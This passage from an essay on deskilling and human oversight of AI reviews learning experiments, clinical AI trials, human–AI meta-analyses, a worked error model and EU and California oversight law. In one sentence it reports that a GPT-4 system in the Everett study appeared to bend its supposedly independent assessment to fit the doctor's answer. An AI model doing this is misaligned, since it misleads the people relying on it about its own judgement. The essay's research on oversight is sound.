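Each chatbot group's score is the books-only group's average plus the study's adjusted difference for that group. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% in relative terms and lowered exam scores by 17%. Students who had used it did not think they had learned less.

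The ordinary chatbot was right only about half the time when the researchers asked it for answers, so students might have learned its mistakes. Bastani and colleagues checked this by matching each exam problem to the practice problem it resembled. If students had absorbed wrong methods, the chatbot should have lowered scores more on exam problems whose practice versions it often got wrong. For a problem on which it always used a wrong method, the estimated extra loss was only 3 points, though the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 5. Most students had just asked for the answer and probably copied the solutions without learning any method, right or wrong, which is closer to never-skilling than to mis-skilling.

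Students with the hint version scored more than twice as high in practice as those with only books. They did no better on the exam, although they believed they had. The hint version therefore seems to have avoided the harm without teaching more than the books did. The experiment can't show whether the hints prevented the harm, because this version also had the right answers.

### When a chatbot helps people learn

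In a more recent experiment, an ordinary chatbot improved learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group was allowed to use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had worked without it answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and those who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later, the group without AI scored 49.5%, and the AI group scored 5.1 points higher. Students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often, but the researchers estimate that this explains at most about a third of the initial gain.

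This result probably differs from those of the other two experiments partly because of what students had to learn. A student who reads a chatbot's explanation of carbon capture can answer questions about it, but people learn debugging and algebra mostly by doing them. The distinction isn't absolute, since Contractor and Reyes cite an earlier programming study in which people with AI did better at modifying code a week later.

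How students used the chatbot mattered here too. About half of those who used it worked with it, mainly by having it explain concepts, and about a third had it do the work for them. On the day, the second group's essays were clearly better than those of students without AI, but they were no better a week later, when everyone wrote alone. Gains were smallest among students with the lowest grades and admission test scores, who might be expected to need the most help.

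AI help can improve learning when the learner is already trying to solve the problem. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* tested 274 people on mathematics problems. Those who received hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who practised without help.

### Doctors in training

Evidence about medical trainees is much thinner. Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, asked eight radiology residents to rate lung damage from COVID-19 on chest X-rays, using a scale from 0 to 18. Each resident rated 50 images without AI, 50 with AI available on request and 50 with its ratings always visible. With AI, the residents made smaller errors and agreed with each other more. When the AI was wrong by more than 3 points, the residents' average error stayed just under 3, so they weren't simply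 copying it.

The paper calls the improvement "upskilling", but the residents could see the AI's ratings as they worked. The researchers didn't test them without AI afterwards, so the study can't show whether they had learned anything. The mammography study by Cîrlig and colleagues has the same limitation, and they say they did not design it to evaluate teaching.

Other studies have used AI as a teaching tool. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. After training, the average score was 38 for residents who had studied alone, 52 for those who had learned with computer-aided software, and 54 for those taught by an expert. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* reports that medical students who trained with AI on 100 cases became better at identifying hip fractures, especially if they had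 started with low scores. In another study, students who trained with AI on only 15 chest X-rays did no better than the control group.

Some of the published evidence is unusable. *Application of an artificial-intelligence–based transesophageal echocardiography simulation system in residency training* reports that 30 residents who trained on an AI simulator outscored 30 who didn't, but a note under its results table reads "Replace numbers with your real data before submission".

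These studies suggest that AI can teach a narrow diagnostic task. To find out whether it causes never-skilling in medicine, researchers would have to follow residents who had AI throughout their training, compare them with residents who didn't, and test both groups without AI. As AI spreads, residents who trained without it will become harder to find.

### Will experts run short?

Never-skilling could eventually leave too few people able to check automated systems. The argument goes like this:

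1. Organisations automate routine cases.
2. Juniors lose the practice they got from those cases.
3. Experts develop only from juniors who have had that practice.
4. Today's experts retire.
5. So in a decade or so there will be too few expert reviewers.

The first two premises hold only where juniors used to see the cases a machine now handles. If specialists had examined all 819 patients in the retinopathy trial before, a trainee working with them would now see only the 238 the software flagged. But if none of the 819 would otherwise have seen a specialist, those 238 would be extra cases for the trainee.

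Where juniors do lose cases, teachers can replace some of the practice. Suppose that 5% of wrist X-rays show a fracture. A trainee would have to read 1,000 routine images to see 50 fractures, but a teacher could put 50 fractures in a set of 100 images and supply the right answer for each. The hip fracture study suggests that this kind of practice can work. However, the trainee would see 50 normal wrists instead of 950, and might learn to expect fractures too often. Simulators can also provide practice with emergencies that a trainee might not see for years. Both methods depend on experts to choose the cases and check the answers.

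Money may be a bigger obstacle. The X-ray reports a junior radiologist writes for a hospital help pay for the training. If software writes those reports, the hospital has to pay for practice that no longer produces anything it needs. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* says companies are already hiring fewer of the junior workers most at risk, though they may have other reasons.

The third premise also assumes that training can't adapt. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting trainees' access to AI until they have basic clinical competence. Such a rule could be hard to enforce. In a pilot for the programmer trial, about 35% of those supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in a second pilot with stricter warnings. These were paid online participants with little at stake, so residents working beside a supervisor might comply more often.

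Schools and employers could also test people without AI before letting them qualify. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied competitive programmers, who can practise with AI but must compete without it. Yao looked for signs of AI use in their practice records, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among recent entrants who reached a major university contest, those whose records had shifted most towards this pattern tended to do better without AI. Yao attributes this to the qualifying process, which filtered out people who used AI instead of practising and kept those who used it to practise better, but the data are only correlational. A test like this can stop unskilled people from qualifying without producing more skilled ones, so it wouldn't prevent a shortage if most candidates failed.

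A shortage would develop slowly. Suppose a hospital network has 60 specialists, two retire each year, and training a replacement takes five years. If the network halves its intake from two trainees a year to one, it keeps 60 specialists for five years because the people already in training still qualify. The number then falls by one a year, to 55 ten years after the cut. If the network notices at that point and restores the intake, the number still falls to 50 before it stabilises. Whether 50 would be too few depends on how much human checking the network still needs.

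The network could fail to spot the problem from staff numbers. It might keep its full 60 specialists while a growing share of them had never learned to work without the software, and it would find out only by testing them with the software off.

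## Whether the human skill is still needed when the machine is better

A hospital network short of specialists might decide that it needs fewer of them. The argument is that if software makes fewer mistakes than specialists, patients are better off when the software decides, and the network can let human skill decline. Keeping a specialist in charge could even do harm, because a person who can overrule a better machine will sometimes do so when the machine is right. Parts of this argument have good evidence behind them, much of it from trials of diagnosis.

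### GPT-4 with and without a doctor

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. A randomly chosen half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. The adjusted difference of 2 percentage points could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

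The 92% is GPT-4's share of the available points, not the share of diagnoses it got right. Twelve of the 19 points for each case were for giving findings for and against three possible diagnoses, and only two were for the final diagnosis, so the scoring favoured thorough written answers. The researchers had also refined their instructions to GPT-4 in advance, while 42 of the 50 doctors used such chatbots less than once a week. GPT-4's score comes from only three runs through the six cases, and its advantage over doctors without it could be anywhere from 2 to 30 percentage points. Clinicians had already picked out and summarised the facts of each case, which is a large part of a doctor's work. Goh and colleagues warn that the result doesn't justify letting such models diagnose without oversight.

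In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used the same six cases to try a better way of combining doctor and machine. They had a version of GPT-4 make its own assessment, compare it with the doctor's and comment on any disagreement. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the AI's opinion first and averaged 85%. The other 43 answered first, averaging 75%, and then revised their answers with the AI's help and averaged 82%. The AI alone averaged 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its abstract. Its lead over the two groups' final scores could be due to chance.

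The new arrangement therefore closed most of the gap, though some of the second group's gain may have come from looking at each case twice. The doctors still didn't improve on the machine. In some transcripts, the AI appeared to have adjusted its supposedly independent assessment to fit what the doctor had written, which would make its agreement less informative.

### Models after GPT-4

A Harvard-led team then tested o1-preview, a later OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, and released the results as a preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the journal Science published the study in April 2026. The model was 19 months old by then.

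On the same six cases, o1-preview had a median score of 97%, but six cases are too few to establish that it was better than doctors with GPT-4 (P = 0.08). The difference was much clearer on five cases about managing a patient's care, which came from *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a randomised trial of 92 doctors. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the doctors with GPT-4 in that trial scored higher than those without it but took longer.

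| Cases and model | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six diagnostic cases, GPT-4 (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Same cases, customised GPT-4 (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Same cases, o1-preview (Brodeur and colleagues) | | | 97% |
| Five management cases, GPT-4 | 34% | 41% | 42% |
| Same cases, o1-preview (Brodeur and colleagues) | | | 86% |

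The Harvard-led study also compared o1, the successor to o1-preview, with two experienced doctors, using the records of 79 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Two other doctors graded the diagnoses and could rarely tell which had come from a machine. At triage, when least was known about the patients, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 52 cases, compared with 43 and 38 for the two doctors. By admission, the figures were 63 for o1 and 60 and 54 for the doctors.

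The model's lead over the better doctor was nine patients at triage and three at admission, and chance may account for some of it. Both doctors were internal medicine specialists, according to Fortune (2026), and emergency doctors might have done better at triage. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency care often depends less on naming the disease than on deciding who needs treatment at once and who can go home. eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* quotes Brodeur's warning that a model could get the diagnosis right and still suggest unnecessary tests that might harm the patient.

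The study tested the models on their own, so it can't show what a doctor working with o1 would achieve. Newer studies often have the same gap. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared eight doctors against a specialised system and four recent general models, including Claude Opus 5, on 150 simulated consultations. It did not test doctors working with AI.

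Doctors can gain from newer models. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, randomly assigned 84 doctors to diagnose five cases with internet search alone or with search and RaDaR, a model trained on rare diseases. RaDaR raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points. That is a large gain, but the objection is about whether adding a doctor makes the machine's diagnoses more accurate.

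### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined this question across 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It reports results as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

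People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). This is the best general evidence that a person can worsen the results of a better machine, though the figure probably overstates the loss slightly, because the higher of two measured scores tends to include some good luck.

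One experiment shows the difference with two tasks on which the AI was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%. They would also have scored 69% by following the AI on a random 78% of the reviews and using their own judgement on the rest, so they may have been unable to tell when the AI was wrong. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Randomly mixing their own answers with the AI's could not give more than 81%, so people must have recognised many of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, or the reverse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

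If that is right, skill matters even when a machine is available, because a person who loses that skill could move from the second situation to the first. But the experiments compared different tasks and didn't follow anyone whose skill was fading.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a successor by the same researchers, covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. Still, the results closely match the earlier ones, so the pattern is probably not limited to older systems. The pattern also contradicts a claim by Oettl and colleagues, who cite a review to argue that teams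 of humans and AI outperform either alone.

In the newer analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that most experiments never told people whether their answers were right. Those that did had somewhat better combined results, though the evidence is tentative. A doctor who learns which patients really had a fracture, for example, can discover where the software tends to fail.

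### Mammograms and colonoscopies

Large screening studies give a more favourable picture of people working with AI. In the Swedish MASAI trial described earlier, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, with no increase in cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. Sánchez reports that AI support also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm.

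MASAI compared readings by AI and usually one radiologist with readings by two radiologists. In most examinations the AI replaced the second radiologist, and the results improved, which supports part of the objection. But the trial had no group in which the AI read alone, so it doesn't show how much the remaining radiologist contributed.

In colonoscopy, a doctor has to steer the camera and remove the growths, so software can't replace the doctor entirely. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of 334,000 colonoscopies at the US Veterans Health Administration. At 42 randomly selected sites, the share of patients with a detected adenoma rose from 50.7% to 54.9% after the sites received detection devices. At 97 sites without the devices, it fell from 51.8% to 51.1%, so the gain relative to those sites was about 5 percentage points. Detection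 of sessile serrated lesions didn't improve.

The devices helped weak performers considerably. Among doctors who had found adenomas in fewer than 40% of patients, 55% rose above that level at the sites with devices, compared with 20% at the others. An editorial published with the study warned that a trainee's lack of skill could also stay hidden until someone removed the devices. The doctors in the device group had the devices available, so the results don't show how they would do without them.

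Strong performers have less to gain from AI assistance. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, randomly assigned 1,356 patients at four excellent Taiwanese centres to colonoscopy with or without detection software. Doctors found adenomas in 58.5% of patients with the software and 53.3% without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Among less experienced doctors, the rates were 58.0% with it and 47.9% without it. Most of the extra growths were tiny, and doctors found no more advanced adenomas with the software, but more patients had to return for early follow-up.

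A person and a machine can help each other only if they make different mistakes. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, compared an AI system with an emergency doctor on 920 chest X-rays and found that their errors partly differed. Combining their findings raised sensitivity but lowered specificity. This is unavoidable if a hospital acts whenever either one reports a problem, because it then gets the false alarms of both. Improving both measures requires someone with the skill to judge which is right when they disagree.

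### Skills that doctors no longer need

A skill that fades may not be worth keeping. Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Rosenbluth that new technology has often made old skills obsolete without doing harm. Doctors in the 18th century examined a patient's heart and lungs without a stethoscope, which many doctors today would struggle to do. Nobody would train them to do it just in case, because a doctor whose stethoscope breaks notices immediately and borrows another.

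Surgery is a closer parallel. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Cleveland, once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic operations wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, he says that 15 to 20 years later, surgeons can use the technology to treat many of those complications without open surgery.

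This is one surgeon's recollection, without complication rates, and the word "many" implies that some patients still need an open operation. The change also took 15 to 20 years. During that time, a younger surgeon in trouble could presumably call an older one who knew the open technique. If every surgeon had lost that skill in the first year, patients might have died before the better tools arrived.

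Oettl and colleagues make a similar argument from calculators, which they say freed mathematicians for harder problems. They think deskilling becomes a legitimate concern only when a machine fully automates a task. It is at least as plausible that deskilling matters more while a person still has to catch the machine's mistakes, as an endoscopist does. Once a reliable machine has taken over completely, nobody needs the old skill, just as nobody needs to do long division quickly.

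These examples suggest that a skill can lapse safely if the tool rarely fails, people can see when it has failed, and they have something else to fall back on. A stethoscope easily meets all three conditions. In keyhole surgery, failure is visible because serious bleeding is hard to miss, and surgeons gained a fallback as the tools improved. With detection software, people can see the failure if the screen goes blank, but not if the software stops marking flat adenomas without warning after a change of camera.

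As a fallback, a hospital could keep a small team of specialists who practise without the software, or return to an older system, instead of relying on the person at the bedside. But the fallback must not fail for the same reason as the main tool. A second copy of the software at another hospital has the same blind spots, and specialists elsewhere can't help if they have lost the skill too.

Ahmad, the gastroenterologist who worried about losing the skill to spot errors, told Rosenbluth that AI differs from older tools because it needs long-term human supervision as conditions change. A stethoscope, for example, stays accurate when a hospital's patients change. Wachter also saw a danger in the present transition, because a doctor used to an AI tool may move to a hospital that doesn't have it.

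### How many errors a person prevents or adds

A worked example can show when a person is worth keeping beside a better machine. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions. Its error rate is 2% in normal conditions, but 5% of the decisions are made in changed conditions that raise the rate to 30%. A practised person has an error rate of 8% in both.

| Arrangement | Errors in 9,500 normal decisions | Errors in 500 decisions during the failure | Total |
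|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 190 | 150 | 340 |
| Practised person takes over for the whole failure | 190 | 40 | 230 |
| Person whose error rate has risen to 16% does the same | 190 | 80 | 270 |
| Practised person takes over for half of the failure | 190 | 95 | 285 |
| The same person also adds one percentage point of error in normal times | 285 | 95 | 380 |

The person is worse than the machine overall and would make 800 errors by deciding every case. Yet someone who takes over at the right time reduces the total from 340 errors to 230, and would still reduce it to 270 if their own error rate doubled to 16%. The last person in the table is as skilled as the first, but causes more errors by occasionally intervening in the 9,500 normal decisions than they prevent during the failure.

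In general, let *q* be the share of decisions that fall in the failure, *f* the machine's error rate during it and *p* the person's. Let *d* be the share of the failure for which the person takes over, and *h* the error rate the person adds in normal times. Having the person there reduces errors if

q × d × (f − p) > (1 − q) × h.

For the last row of the table, the left side is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.22, or 0.0055, and the right side is 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.0095. The two sides would be equal if the person added about 0.6 percentage points of error in normal times instead of one.

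The machine's normal error rate of 2% doesn't appear in the formula. A machine that scores better on tests therefore strengthens the case for removing the person only if it also changes a quantity in the formula, for example by failing less often or by making each human correction more likely to be a mistake.

Skill enters the formula through *p*, but it probably affects *d* and *h* too. Someone who is out of practice is less likely to notice that the machine has gone wrong. If their error rate is 16% and they take over for only a quarter of the failure, they prevent about 18 errors out of 340, and an extra 0.2 percentage points of error in normal times would cancel this out. Relying on a person whose skill has faded this far could be worse than having no safeguard, especially if it keeps the organisation from arranging another.

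Some errors may also do more harm than others. In the last row of the table, the person prevents 55 errors during the failure and adds 95 in normal times. The person is still worth keeping if the failure-period errors are more than about 1.7 times as harmful as the others, perhaps because they include more missed cancers.

The evidence on real systems is mostly about *h*. In the hotel-review task, letting people overrule the AI lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points, far more than the example could tolerate. In the bird task it raised accuracy by 17 points, so the people would have been worth having even if the AI never went through a bad period. A hospital can find out whether its own doctors raise or lower accuracy by comparing the machine alone with the machine and a doctor on the same ordinary cases. Few researchers make this comparison. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis*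 included a score for the AI alone.

It's much harder to estimate *q* and *f*, because they describe a failure that may not have happened yet. The result also depends heavily on them. If the failure affects 1% of decisions instead of 5%, a practised person who takes over for half of it prevents only 11 errors in 10,000 decisions. If that person also added 0.1 percentage points of error in normal times, almost all of the benefit would be lost. If the failure affects 20% of decisions, the same person prevents 220 errors and could add more than 2.5 percentage points of error in normal times before doing net harm.

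## Human involvement that keeps judgement and skill in use

A person working beside a more accurate machine helps only by noticing when it fails and otherwise leaving most of its decisions alone. Appointing someone to this job doesn't make them able to do it. *Human oversight* is any arrangement by which a person monitors, corrects, overrides or stops a system. It is effective if it prevents more harm from the system's errors than it adds, which is possible only under four conditions:

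- The person has independent information about the case, beyond the system's output.
- They have enough time to use it.
- They are competent to judge the case without the system.
- They have the authority to refuse the output, and can do so without putting their own job at risk.

Oversight can fail if any one of these is missing. The clerk with a bare screen and two buttons had authority but no information. The Patriot operators could veto a launch, but they had only ten seconds to do it and their displays were confusing. Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who explained Robodebt's error to the head of her department, had information and competence but couldn't stop the scheme.

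The four conditions allow a person to catch an error, but they don't ensure that the person tries. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose a similar list that includes self-control and fitting intentions. A law can require an employer to give reviewers information and authority, but it can't easily make them stay alert when the work is dull.

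### European law

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and contest the result.

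Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations are tempted to add a signature and claim that a human decided. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that a token gesture isn't enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human review of decisions to dismiss drivers was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

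The EU AI Act is more specific about oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

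These two articles cover competence and authority well. They are weaker on information, because understanding a system's output does not give an overseer another source to check it against. They cover time only by implication, as part of "support". Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticise governance frameworks in general for listing what overseers must be able to do but saying little about whether they realistically can. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since the doctors in Pakistan followed wrong advice after a course on evaluating AI critically.

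Article 14 did not yet apply in December 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as recruitment, credit and life and health insurance, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The political agreement behind the change also allows limits on the Act's requirements where product safety law already has equivalent rules (De Smedt, *Digital Omnibus On AI*, 2026).

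Systems already on the market before these dates fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule covers those intended for public authorities. A private clinic could therefore buy established polyp-detection software in July 2028 and use it for ten years without Article 14 applying.

The amending law also softened the AI literacy duty, which already applies. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now have to take measures to support its development. Overseers of high-risk systems must still be competent under a separate requirement.

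### American state laws

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* describes two rules. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system must have a human corroborate the decision, and may not use the output if the human can't. The law doesn't define "primarily", so employers may argue that they relied mainly on something else.

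National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that reviews timecards and reports that an employee is chronically absent. A human reviewer checks the employee's file and finds that they were on protected leave, so the employer can't use the system's output to dismiss them.

The reviewer in this example had independent information, but the law lets reviewers corroborate a decision using the same data that produced the output. A reviewer who only rechecked the timecards would find the same absences and confirm the mistake. Likewise, an officer who recalculated Mia's Robodebt bill from the same annual income figure would have arrived at the same false debt.

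SB 947 does better on authority. An employer that relies primarily on a system's output can't use it until a person has found support for it, so a reviewer who can't tell whether the output is right has to reject it. Under many other oversight rules, the output stands unless a person finds a reason to overrule it.

SB 947 is narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2025. The vetoed bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* reports that a few other states are preparing similar laws. A second new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

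California and Arizona have laws that limit automated health insurance denials. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has allowed only a physician or another licensed professional, competent in the clinical issues involved, to deny care as medically unnecessary. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement.

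None of these laws sets a minimum time for each case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the figure is right, licensed doctors with full authority signed most of those denials without time to read the files.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

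Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they mostly depend on people doing things that research suggests they can't do reliably, such as judging the quality of an algorithm's advice and overruling it when it is wrong. An oversight rule that people can't reliably carry out makes a flawed system seem acceptable, so an agency adopts one that it would otherwise have had to reject. It also shifts blame for errors from the agency and the vendor to the front-line worker who approved the output.

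Green proposes that before an agency deploys an algorithm, it must justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification.

One reply is that flawed oversight can still be better than none. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong about half as often when staff had taken part as when the computer worked alone, so the staff do not appear to have made things worse. However, the case also fits Green's argument, because the agency could point to its staff's involvement and still wrongly accused thousands of people.

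A better reply is that checking a decision before it takes effect differs from hearing an appeal afterwards. A reviewer who has only the file may catch few errors, but in an appeal the person affected can supply facts that the system never had, such as Mia's payslips. A right to human intervention, like the one in the GDPR, is therefore useful even if routine checking achieves little. That right helps only people who know about the decision and can contest it, and some Robodebt recipients never received the letter.

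Neither reply is a reason for an agency to rely on its oversight without testing it first. The agency could run the system on a few hundred old cases with known answers, include some wrong outputs, and count how many of these its reviewers catch in the time they would normally have. If they caught 10%, the agency would know that using the system means accepting most of its errors. Some methods for raising that percentage, or for keeping it from falling over the years, have more evidence behind them than others.

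### Deciding before seeing the output

A doctor who has to record an answer before seeing the software's has to examine the case. Any disagreement with the software is then visible, whereas a doctor who sees the software's answer first may never form a different one. Sánchez calls this way of working "calibrated reliance". The clinician forms hypotheses first, treats the software's output as one piece of evidence, and looks into any conflict. Sánchez presents this as an idea that still needs testing.

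In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked about 200 people to choose ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw its advice straight away with an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it. With these extra steps, people accepted wrong advice less often than with explanations alone. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, which could make such designs hard to sell.

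The MASAI breast screening trial also used this order. Its radiologists read each mammogram without the software's marks and then with them, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026). This may help explain why the trial didn't find the losses seen in the NHS experiment on unmarked cancers. But every radiologist in the AI group followed this order, so the trial can't show how much the order contributed.

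Deciding before seeing the AI's opinion doesn't always improve accuracy. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's opinion first. People can also be reluctant to change an answer once they have given it.

Deciding first may not preserve skill, even though the person practises on every case. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested whether people learn this way, using similar nutrition questions. People who answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation made better decisions, but learned nothing they could use later without the AI. People did learn when the AI gave them an explanation without a recommendation and left them to work out the answer. These were short experiments with beginners, so they don't show whether an expert's existing skill would fade more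 slowly.

The main drawback is the time it takes, because the person does the whole task before the software helps. A hospital can recover some of that time elsewhere, as in MASAI, where one reader instead of two examined most mammograms.

### Prompts to think again

A simpler method is to interrupt people with a question, such as "What else could this be?", before they confirm a decision. The idea comes from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. The question is meant to switch people from fast to slow thinking.

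The evidence for this is weak. Sánchez reports that interventions aimed only at correcting doctors' biases have had inconsistent benefits, and that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biases do. A prompt to think harder won't help a doctor consider a disease they have never heard of. Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend adding friction at strategic points in an AI agent's work, acknowledge that people don't easily switch to deliberate thinking in the middle of a task.

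Prompts also lose their effect when they are repeated. In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed studies in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many of those alerts were probably unhelpful, so overriding them was often right, but the habit makes it easier to dismiss an important one. Doctors are more likely to consider a prompt that appears only when the software and the patient's record disagree, say in one case in fifty, than one that appears every time.

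### Explanations and evidence

An explanation might help a person spot bad reasoning behind a wrong answer, but it can also make the wrong answer more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The clinical results described earlier were mixed.

Showing people the underlying evidence may be more useful. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 non-experts to judge an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Everyone could open the two documents each verdict was based on. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest saw only its confidence score. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

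In every condition, people most often named the documents as their most useful source. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but went back to them if the explanation seemed poor. The more people trusted the AI, the more they relied on its explanations rather than the documents. This is a problem for oversight because the documents were the better check, and the people who most needed a check were the least likely to use them.

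Checking was unusually easy in the experiment because the documents opened in the same window. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people had to follow links to sources and did so only 22% to 28% of the time. A hospital that wants doctors to check an AI's summary of a patient's history should probably put the original note beside each statement rather than behind a link.

Explanations can also come from colleagues instead of the software. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of software that drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. Planning became 15% faster, but after a few months one specialist admitted, "I approve too quickly." The researchers added a display that showed clinicians which colleagues had changed or accepted earlier plans, when, and why.

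Such a display could encourage clinicians to copy each other, or let managers monitor them. The researchers kept the records from management and let clinicians hide their names. The 42 participants thought the display was safe enough, and the researchers report that it helped them rely on the software more carefully. This evidence comes from interviews, workshops and sessions in which people thought aloud as they worked. It doesn't show that clinicians caught more errors or planned better with the software off.

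### Sending only uncertain cases to people

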